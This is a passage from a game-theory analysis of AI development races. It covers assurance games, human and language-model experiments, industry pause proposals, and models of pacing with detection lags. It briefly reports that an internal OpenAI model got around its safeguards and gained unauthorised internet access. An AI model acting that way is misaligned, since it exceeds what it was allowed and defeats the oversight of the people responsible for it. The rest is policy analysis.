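Each round also has its own payoffs. With safe development as restraint, these are R = 1.0, S = 0.6, T = 2.4 and P = 2.0. Unsafe development is better whatever the other company does, and both do better if both choose it, so a single round is a deadlock. The incentive to be safe comes only from the setback at the end. If each company had to choose one action for the whole race, the rules would give these average payoffs:

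| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game (q\* = 68%) |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game (q\* = 3%) |

In the experiment, though, players can switch between rounds. Against a company that is always safe, one unsafe round at the start wins the whole prize with little risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this strategy earns an average of about 97, compared with 59 for staying safe. So mutual restraint holds only if each company would respond to the other's unsafe choices, and the experiment is not a pure test of assurance. The setback also hurts only the winner, whereas in the worked model a company that holds back alone also suffers from its rival's catastrophe.

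People chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% risk levels. Their evolutionary model predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% to about 2% between those levels, so it was wrong about both how often people choose unsafe development and how they respond to higher risk. The other company's last move predicted people's choices better than the risk level did, and people who had fallen behind took more risks. These last two findings come from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of risk levels.

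In the main comparison, each of the seven language models played 30 races against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, but most models showed only a few. A model with nearly the same average as people may therefore still be a poor stand-in for them.

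It isn't always clear that a model understands the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, and larger models may do much better. But when a player chooses safe development, that shows little about whether it trusts its rival unless it can follow the game.

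### Stag hunts between language models

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, includes a more direct test of assurance games. Cobben, Huang and colleagues used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a simple game. In most of the tests, two copies of the same model played the two sides.

Across all the games, 15 models chose what was best for both sides together 61% of the time. (The paper also reports a figure of 62%, which is the starting level for six models in a later test.) In the 317 stag hunts, the average was 57%. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the stag hunts and the prisoner's dilemmas.

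| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved most like a player that cares only about its own payoff and trusts the other side. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunts, where cooperation can be in their own interest, than in the prisoner's dilemmas, where it can't. Their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas must therefore come from something other than the payoffs. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found more concern for everyone's welfare in cases that ended well, and more talk of maximising payoffs in cases that ended badly.

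The wording of the task also affects models' choices. Models were less likely to choose what was best for both sides when explicit payoffs were added to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game where mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both. When they saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, without a story, they defected about 91% of the time. A model's behaviour in an abstract game may therefore be a poor predictor of the advice it would give a government about an arms race.

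The 57% average also combines stag hunts with different critical beliefs, because the stories only had to have the four payoffs in the right order. It therefore can't show whether models, like students, cooperate more when the critical belief is lower. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A model probably also coordinates more easily when it plays a copy of itself. Across all the games, results were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss.

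Cobben and colleagues then described various institutions to six of the models. Telling them that a trusted mediator had recommended an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. These are averages over all the games, so the effects in stag hunts alone could be quite different.

### From students to boards and governments

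The students in these experiments played for small sums. Van Huyck and colleagues' players could earn between about $6 and $35 in two hours, and Dal Bó and colleagues' earned $34 on average. A board or a government has much more at stake, but it wouldn't necessarily coordinate better, because higher stakes also increase the loss a player suffers when others don't cooperate. In Battalio and colleagues' three games, players chose stag least often when that loss was largest relative to the gain from cooperating.

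The experiments also leave out large losses. Van Huyck and colleagues added 60 cents to every payoff so that nobody could lose money, and the lowest payoff in Heinemann and colleagues' game was zero. A government that fears defeat or extinction may react to S much more strongly than a student who fears earning nothing in one round.

Boards and governments also get less practice than the students, who played up to 75 rounds. Payoffs affected the students' choices more as they gained experience. Across Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 games, the share choosing stag ranged from 39% to 84% in the first round and from 9% to 97% in the last. The first round is probably the better comparison for a decision that a board makes once, and the critical belief matters less in that round.

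Unlike a student in an experiment, an AI company's board can take weeks to decide, hire advisers, and study a rival whose name and record it knows. But the student sees the payoffs on a screen, while the board has to work out its own, and its members may disagree about them. Experiments that set R above T can show how people behave in an assurance game, but not whether the directors of an AI company are playing one.

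## Conditional offers and going first

The students in these experiments chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. AI developers can make offers in public, and one of them can stop first while the others watch. In 2026 the leading companies mostly made offers that depended on what others did, though Anthropic also took a few steps alone.

### What the companies have offered

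The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, but it commits no company to anything. Its signers include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman wanted labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

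On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each with its own condition:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever the others did, and called on governments to require it of its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This needs the whole industry, and also government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
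- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

Amodei values the unilateral step because it would let outsiders verify later promises to slow down, though the step itself doesn't slow anything down. He compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Berkowitz reported that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down in the second step only by as much as US companies lead China.

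Leaders of three rival labs answered the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these replies commits a company to slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Three days later, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat".

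If the charge is right, a slowdown that freezes the order of the race is worth more to the leading companies, which raises their R and makes their offers easier to believe. It is worth less to the companies behind them, which gives those companies a reason to refuse. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, identified the wider problem that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates from inside it. The White House Accord also did not supply the government support that Amodei's second step requires, since it does not address the speed of development.

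OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, with no incident prompting it, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and for longer if its safety work fell short, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

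None of this depends on what OpenAI or Google does. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced it, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and argues mainly for legislation that would bind every company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. They want labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI can become, with safeguards required before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Their offer is conditional on an agreement. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

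One promise in Amodei's second essay depends on Anthropic's view of the danger rather than on its rivals' conduct. He believes that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In the basic worked model, no danger short of certainty would make a self-interested developer keep this promise while a rival raced. But if rivals believed the promise, and thought Anthropic's estimate of the danger could rise high enough to trigger it, it would supply the top dominance region that the global game lacked. Restraint can spread from that region to lower estimates of danger. Amodei named no level of danger at which Anthropic would stop, so rivals can't tell where the region would begin.

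### Why the first mover should restrain

Suppose Lab A decides first, and Lab B sees that decision before making its own. The danger is 15% and l = 10. If A restrains, B gets 0 by restraining and −5 by racing, so it restrains. If A races, B gets −22 by restraining and −13.5 by racing, so it races. A can work out both replies, so it knows it is choosing between 0 and −13.5, and it restrains.

Mutual racing was an equilibrium when the labs chose without seeing each other's choices, but it is no longer a sensible outcome when A moves first. A doesn't have to guess what B expects it to do, because B will see what A has done. Moving first doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, such as the game at 5% danger. If A restrained, B would race, because racing would give B 5 and restraining would give it 0. A would then get −14, compared with −4.5 if both raced, so A races.

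A may not know which kind of rival it has. If it restrains, it gets R from a rival that prefers to match it and S from one that always races. If it races, it gets P from either. Going first is therefore the better choice when the probability that the rival will match restraint is at least

**(P − S) / (R − S)**

The next table compares this with the critical belief for simultaneous choices.

| Danger | Loss from losing (l) | Confidence needed when both choose at once | Confidence needed to go first |
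|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 63% | 39% |
| 15% | 90 | 89% | 47% |
| 20% | 10 | 44% | 31% |
| 20% | 90 | 80% | 44% |

Going first requires less confidence than choosing simultaneously, because a developer that races openly cannot expect to race alone. In the worked model with two equal developers, P lies exactly halfway between T and S, so a first mover never needs better than even odds that the other will also show restraint, provided the race is an assurance game. The fear of losing matters much less here than it did when both sides chose at once.

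The advantage grows with the number of developers. Suppose five developers choose in turn at 15% danger with l = 10, all five must restrain, and racers share the chance of winning. The first needs to be 63% confident that each of the other four will restrain, compared with 89% when all five choose at once.

The argument needs three things to hold.

- The rival has to see the restraint and believe it. At 15% danger with l = 10, B restrains only if it is at least 63% sure that A's pause is real, so visibility moves the need for trust from A to B without removing it. A halt in product releases is easy to see, but it doesn't show whether training has stopped. Evaluators inside the company could.
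- The rival's R has to be above its T. A company that puts the danger at 5% sees a chance to win and takes it.
- The first mover has to be able to bear the loss while it waits for a reply. If waiting costs it the whole race, that loss is P − S, or 8.5 in this example.

A conditional offer seems to avoid the third problem. A developer that says "we will stop once you have stopped" risks nothing, and if it is sincere, it tells its rival that it would match restraint. That could give the rival the 39% confidence it needs to go first. But if both developers only offer to go second, neither stops. An always-racer can also make the same offer, as with the promises Aumann discussed, because it wants the other side to stop.

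### Stopping whatever the others do

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a much stronger position, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), in *Against SURA*. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition, under which companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, their employees should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if no other country does. Alexander adds that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the others keep racing.

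Defined like this, SURA does not depend on what a rival does. A developer at 15% danger that is sure its rival will race loses 8.5 by following it. But a developer that believes the danger is high enough needs little confidence that its rival will follow. At 90% danger with l = 10, a race is worth −81 and stopping alone −82, so a developer would go first on a 1.2% chance that its rival would follow. According to Mowshowitz, the other grounds for SURA include the view that racing to superintelligence under these conditions is wrong in itself, which calculating payoffs cannot settle.

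Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it will probably fail, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore lies in his Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under it, the companies most concerned with alignment race now and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

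Plan C assumes that careful companies will hold back for each other at the critical moment, but that nobody else will. It also requires a lead long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month. Amodei has said, according to ABC News, that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With so little time, the careful companies would have to trust one another quickly, after racing each other for years.

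Decker (2026) defends the lead on other grounds in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize. Decker argues that safety work takes resources that companies can spare only if they are ahead, and that if the leaders stopped now, the followers would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This assumes that the followers keep going, so q is close to zero. Decker also thinks that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least the next three years. A developer that holds both views has little reason to pause now, even if it could persuade others to join.

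Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause may well not happen. But he doubts that calls to stop hurt the fallback. He thinks extreme calls could, but expects more reasonable ones to help even under Plan C, though he isn't sure whether the effect would be positive or negative. His reply depends more on how governments and the public would react, which the two-player model leaves out, than on whether a rival company would follow.

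### When both sides think they are the careful one

Buterin's main objection to Plan C is that anyone else who believed they were in the right could use it just as well. He compares it with openly nationalist calls for the United States to win the race and finds the reasoning much the same: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first. He prefers to follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

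A similar problem appears in the worked model. When each developer thought there was only a 20% chance that its rival was the more worried one, racing extended to danger levels of up to 36% instead of 18%. Tan's saviour premium gives a developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's another reason to race. Two companies can both follow Plan C sincerely while each considers the other one of the careless companies it has to beat.

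Alexander answered that he had been asking for a mutual pause all along, and failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the reply at length. Alexander rejects the idea that if bargaining fails, the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine alone to stop fighting, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

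In both comparisons, the other side has already chosen or is certain to choose wrongly, so racing is the better reply in an assurance game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparisons therefore support Alexander's advice only after the attempt to coordinate has failed, and a developer can't use them to judge whether its rival would have followed it.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens for their good intentions or arrest both groups. The comparison supports regulating the whole industry, because it concerns what an outsider with power over both racers should do. It is of little help in working out the best move for a company that has no such government to rely on.

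*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog, shows how easily people mix up these positions. The supporter proposes that China and the United States both slow down the training of new models. The opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead during the pause. The supporter agrees that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and would gladly discuss that. But the opponent has fixed q at zero from the start, and so cannot consider any mutual agreement.

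### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the proposal. In the version Irving defends, one leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and invites other companies and countries to help adapt and strengthen the definition of the pause over time. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

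A company that stops alone and for good gives up the race and gets S, while one that pauses briefly and then resumes loses only some of its chance of winning. Suppose that at 15% danger with l = 10, an unanswered pause cuts that chance from 50% to 40%, lowering the company's payoff from −13.5 to −15.2. It should still pause if it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival will follow, compared with 39% if it had to stop for good. With l = 90, the required chance for a temporary pause is still only 15%.

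Irving's plan needs only a modest chance that the other side will respond and a pause short enough for the company to recover from, so he doesn't have to assume that the other side can be trusted. Alexander's objection to surrender is weak against this plan, because the company resumes racing if the other side doesn't respond.

Irving also denies that a conditional promise is simply easier to ask for than a unilateral pause. A company that promises to pause if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what they are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses by itself can define the pause in terms of its own teams and training runs.

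Irving seems right about how a pause begins. But the company that pauses still has to judge whether anyone has followed before it decides to resume, and that evidence may be just as ambiguous. While the evidence is unclear, both companies keep racing under a conditional promise, whereas under Irving's plan one has already stopped.

### How much a short pause costs, and how much it shows

Anthropic's own delay gives some idea of what a company can lose by going first. ABC News reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because US companies are so close together. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, so each week of delay meant giving up more progress. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the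 announcement, although one day's movement can have many causes.

Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the effect of the delay far lower. He estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Most progress continues because research goes on while the training run waits. In his model, the 14-day waiting period has a larger effect. Applied throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

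If these estimates are right, Anthropic would lose little by going first by this much. But a pause that sacrifices so little is also weak evidence of a company's motives. Suppose an always-racer puts the danger at 5%, and a failed pause would again cut its chance of winning by ten points. It would lose 1.9 if the pause failed and gain 9.5 if the pause fooled its rival into stopping for good, so it would pause insincerely if it saw more than about a one-in-six chance of success. A rival therefore shouldn't conclude much from a short delay alone. It learns more if the pause continues and evaluators can confirm that research has stopped too. How soon each side could detect a return to racing is a question for a model of restraint over time.

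OpenAI's September delay is harder to read as a signal because it followed a failure in the company's own systems. It shows that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but not that it would stop to encourage Anthropic to do the same. Anthropic's delay comes closer to going first, although Amodei attributed it to a higher safety standard and did not make its length depend on whether others joined.

### Pausing before negotiating with China

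The AI Futures Project would take a similar approach between states. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. It would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China, alongside efforts to slow China down.

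This plan assumes that China may prefer mutual restraint but doubts American intentions. If that is wrong, the United States loses some of its lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. He thinks that lead limits what democracies can do alone. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary and a pause is worth trying as a way to get one.

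The rule for resuming is a weak point. A Chinese government that meant to race would have good reason to hide its intention and keep talking while it caught up. The United States would have to decide in advance how long to wait, or what evidence would end the pause. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart, but this is weak evidence of how China would respond to a pause, because no pause had happened yet.

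### Should the leader or the laggard go first?

One argument is that the developer furthest behind should stop first, because it gives up the least. In the worked model at 15% danger with l = 10, the confidence a developer needs to go first rises in proportion to its chance of winning a contested race.

| Chance of winning if both race | Confidence needed to stop first |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 25% | 19% |
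| 50% | 39% |
| 75% | 58% |
| 95% | 73% |

A developer with a 5% chance of winning the race should stop even if it thinks the leader is very unlikely to follow. If the leader also prefers mutual restraint, it then stops too, and the laggard has ended the race while giving up almost nothing.

This assumes that the leader is as likely to lose control when it races alone as when it has a rival. If racing alone cut the danger from 15% to 8%, as in the earlier example, the leader would keep racing. The laggard might still be glad that it had stopped, because its payoff of −16.4 is better than a contested race for any developer with less than about a one-in-three chance of winning. But the two would not have reached mutual restraint, since the leader would still be racing, though more safely. A pause by a company that was losing anyway also shows little about its motives, and the others may suspect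 that it wants to hold them back.

Amodei argues that a leading company can influence its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible, and recruits who choose Anthropic because of it tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This works by changing what rivals gain from safety, so they don't need to trust Anthropic. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards that he considers far too low. He also notes that Amodei accepts that a company can still lead by example from second place.

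In the table, whoever stops first loses the whole race if nobody follows. But a leader that pauses for less time than its lead can restart in front, or at least level, while the same pause would put an equal competitor behind. A leader's pause is also better evidence than a laggard's that it wants the others to stop too, because the leader gives up some of its lead.

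## Restraint over time and delay in detecting a rival's race

A developer that pauses can start again if its rival keeps racing, so its loss from restraining alone depends on how soon it finds out. The one-shot model leaves this out, because each side chooses once and a lone restrainer cannot change its choice to avoid the payoff S. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh wrote after Amodei's September essay, models two firms that can change speed at any moment.

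### A moving safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which could mean alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. When it is above that level, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per unit of time, rises as the gap between capability and safety grows.

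Until a catastrophe happens, a firm's profit at any moment is

**exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)**

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance by the same amount.

Restraint in this model means pacing, which is moving at speed g along the safety threshold instead of stopping. If both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the danger grows too. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the growing danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is with the true, rising hazard. If firms discount future profits at rate r, then per unit of current profit

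**R = 1 / (r − g(α − β))**

**P = 1 / (r − (α − β) + effective hazard)**

### Three levels of danger

The main theorem divides the possible levels of effective hazard into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, so this is a deadlock.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
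- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs measure what a firm gives up by slowing down. A firm that slows alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, it recovers (1 − g)β, because the rival's slower progress does it less harm. The middle region is therefore wider when each firm's progress does more harm to the other.

That middle region is the assurance problem. The model does not determine which equilibrium the firms play, even though each can see and respond to the other's speed instantly.

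Instant visibility removes the prisoner's dilemma. If one firm stops pacing, its rival immediately starts racing too, so the first firm never races alone and T is no higher than P. Pacing can then last whenever both firms prefer it to a race.

Faster safety research can also remove the racing equilibrium. Suppose α is 2 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, so the firms are no longer in the middle region and pacing is the only equilibrium left. Greater patience has a similar effect when the hazard rises over time, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race.

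### A leader that slows down alone

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the firms are in the middle region. Mutual pacing is worth 0.400 and mutual racing 0.345.

One firm has a small lead, with a capability of 0.20 that matches the level of safety, while its rival is at 0.10. The leader slows to the pace of safety, but the rival races and catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profit stays flat because the gain from its own progress (2 × 1/2) cancels the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). If the rival then keeps racing, the leader starts racing again too. Slowing down first gives the leader 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout, so it does better not to slow down against a rival that always races.

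The loss is only 1.5%, though, and if the rival starts pacing once it is level, the leader gets 0.370. By the formula for going first, (P − S)/(R − S), the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will pace. The leader can't learn which equilibrium it is in until it has given up its lead, because in both equilibria a follower races until it draws level.

The leader gives up more by running the test when its lead is longer. If the gap is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the leader needs to be 48% confident that its rival will follow. At 0.3, slowing down straight away isn't worthwhile even if the leader is certain of this.

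Restraint can also come too late. Suppose two level firms are already above the safety threshold and would have to pause until safety caught up. With the same payoffs and a constant hazard of 0.9, they prefer to keep racing if they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing firms that start at the threshold get that far in 0.12 units of time. Beyond that point, they wouldn't pause even if they trusted each other completely, because a pause would cost them too much profit and the danger would continue while they waited.

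### When a rival's progress is hidden

AI companies don't see each other's speed instantly, since they use their newest models internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, each firm's progress becomes visible only after a lag L, when it deploys the result. A pacing firm switches to racing when it sees that its rival has raced, but by then the rival has built a lead of (1 − g)L. Both firms race at the same speed from then on, so the lead is permanent.

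Secrecy therefore brings back the temptation to race alone. In the middle region, if the hazard also has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only when the lag L is no longer than L\*, the lag at which T has risen to equal R. Below the middle region, no lag is short enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, while above it pacing can last at any lag.

The next table shows results from the paper's formulas for two firms that start out even, with the payoffs above and a constant hazard of 0.9. Each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees its rival racing. R stays at 0.400 and P at 0.345.

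| Lag L | T (race in secret) | S (pace until the race shows) | Critical belief q\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0.372 | 0.297 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.389 | 0.275 | 87% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.265 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.258 | None (prisoner's dilemma) |

With no lag, a firm loses nothing by trying pacing, because it can respond as soon as its rival starts to race. As the lag grows, secret racing becomes more profitable and a firm that trusted its rival loses more, and both effects raise q\*. L\* is about 0.61 here. At that lag, a secret racer builds a large enough lead before discovery to earn about two and a half times as much as its rival.

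A lag below L\* allows pacing but doesn't ensure it. Racing becomes risk dominant once the lag passes about 0.13, roughly a fifth of L\*. Between 0.13 and 0.61, both firms would keep pacing if they already expected each other to, but a firm with no evidence about its rival would race.

When the danger is lower, restraint also requires faster detection. L\* falls to 0.35 with a constant hazard of 0.8, and to 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6. These lags are in the model's units of time, so they can't be read as months or years.

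Fast inspection addresses Tan's objection to voluntary pauses by lowering T and raising S. The trust two firms already have may then be enough for both to pause.

### Shortening the lag

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten or eliminate the detection lag. METR had similar access when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). To support pacing, though, an evaluator would have to tell rivals promptly when a company speeds up, and a report every few months may be too slow.

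Another way is to tie internal use to public release. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to amend the waiting period that Amodei proposed for legislation, so that a new model would also have to be publicly available for at least 90 days before a lab could use it to build a successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, likewise argues that labs should use only publicly released models for their own research. Using METR's data, Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on the AECI capability index between late February and late September 2026.

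Neither rule would eliminate the lag, since a lab could finish a model and keep it secret. But the lab couldn't use that model to build the next one, so its hidden lead would be at most about one generation.

The drawback is that release itself may be dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who think some of the models they worry about should not be released by anyone. Showing those models to an evaluator looks like a better form of disclosure than releasing them. A lab bound by Patel's or Brinton's rule could still keep such a model private, but it could not use the model in its research.

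Any limit on the detection lag would also need revising as research speeds up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* notes that two months of inside information could represent far more progress during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. In the model, if racing and safety research both doubled in speed, a rival could build twice the lead during the same lag before being detected.

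### Why algorithms are harder to watch than compute

Some kinds of progress take longer to detect than others. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks that restraint on computing power is much easier to check than restraint on algorithms. A few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, and large data centres need a lot of power and visible infrastructure. Algorithmic research has no comparable physical signs, although it needs computing power for experiments. The United States might be confident that China had built no new data centres, yet be unable to rule out a secret state project using untracked chips.

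Better algorithms also make hidden chips more useful over time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the project with 10% could take from about 17 months to almost four years. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving less computing power for experiments, while automated research might speed it up.

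Carlsmith concludes from this that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a pause for at least a few years, especially if its limits on computing power became stricter over time. He is much less hopeful about pauses lasting decades. Watching algorithmic research closely enough to be sure of such a long pause would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

Pacing is harder to verify than a complete halt. Inspectors of a halt need only confirm that nobody is advancing, but pacing also requires them to judge whether safety has advanced enough to allow the next step. That may require access to a company's most sensitive technical secrets. A neutral regulator could handle these secrets within one country, but if an international body employed Chinese inspectors, the United States would probably assume that its secrets would leak to China, and perhaps on to the hidden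 projects that the inspectors were there to prevent. Such leaks could help a cheat catch up.

### Small steps that can be undone

A developer can risk less on its rival by restraining a little at a time. In the one-shot model at 15% danger with l = 10, going first put 8.5 at risk and required 39% confidence that the rival would restrain too. Suppose the developer divides its restraint into ten equal steps and takes each one only after its rival has matched the last. If the rival doesn't match the first step, the developer loses 0.85. If the rival will match either every step or none, the developer should take the first step when the chance of a match is at least 6%.

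Small steps help because the developer can use the result of the first to decide whether to take the other nine. They don't make a single exchange more attractive. If one matched step brought only a tenth of the benefit and nothing followed, the gain and the loss would shrink in proportion, so the developer would still need 39%.

The amount at stake and the confidence required also depend on the lag. If news of the rival's reply arrives three steps late, a developer that keeps going without waiting for it has 2.55 at stake before it learns anything, and needs to be 16% confident. It could wait for news before each step, but most of the race would continue in the meantime, and firms that get too far above the safety threshold no longer want to pause.

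A rival that secretly wants to win would also match the early steps, because it gives up little by slowing down when the other side does and can speed up again later. Matched steps are therefore better evidence of what a rival will do next than of what it will do when it is close to winning, so inspection has to continue after the last step.

Carlsmith favours a gradual approach for a different reason. He thinks the picture of a single pause that solves the safety problem and then ends misleads people. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a way to approve the next stage. This is close to pacing, and it gives each side repeated chances to check whether the other is keeping to the agreement.

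### When stopping is final

Some restraint is hard to undo, such as disbanding a company's research teams. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that cannot restart once they stop. The danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither continues beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too.

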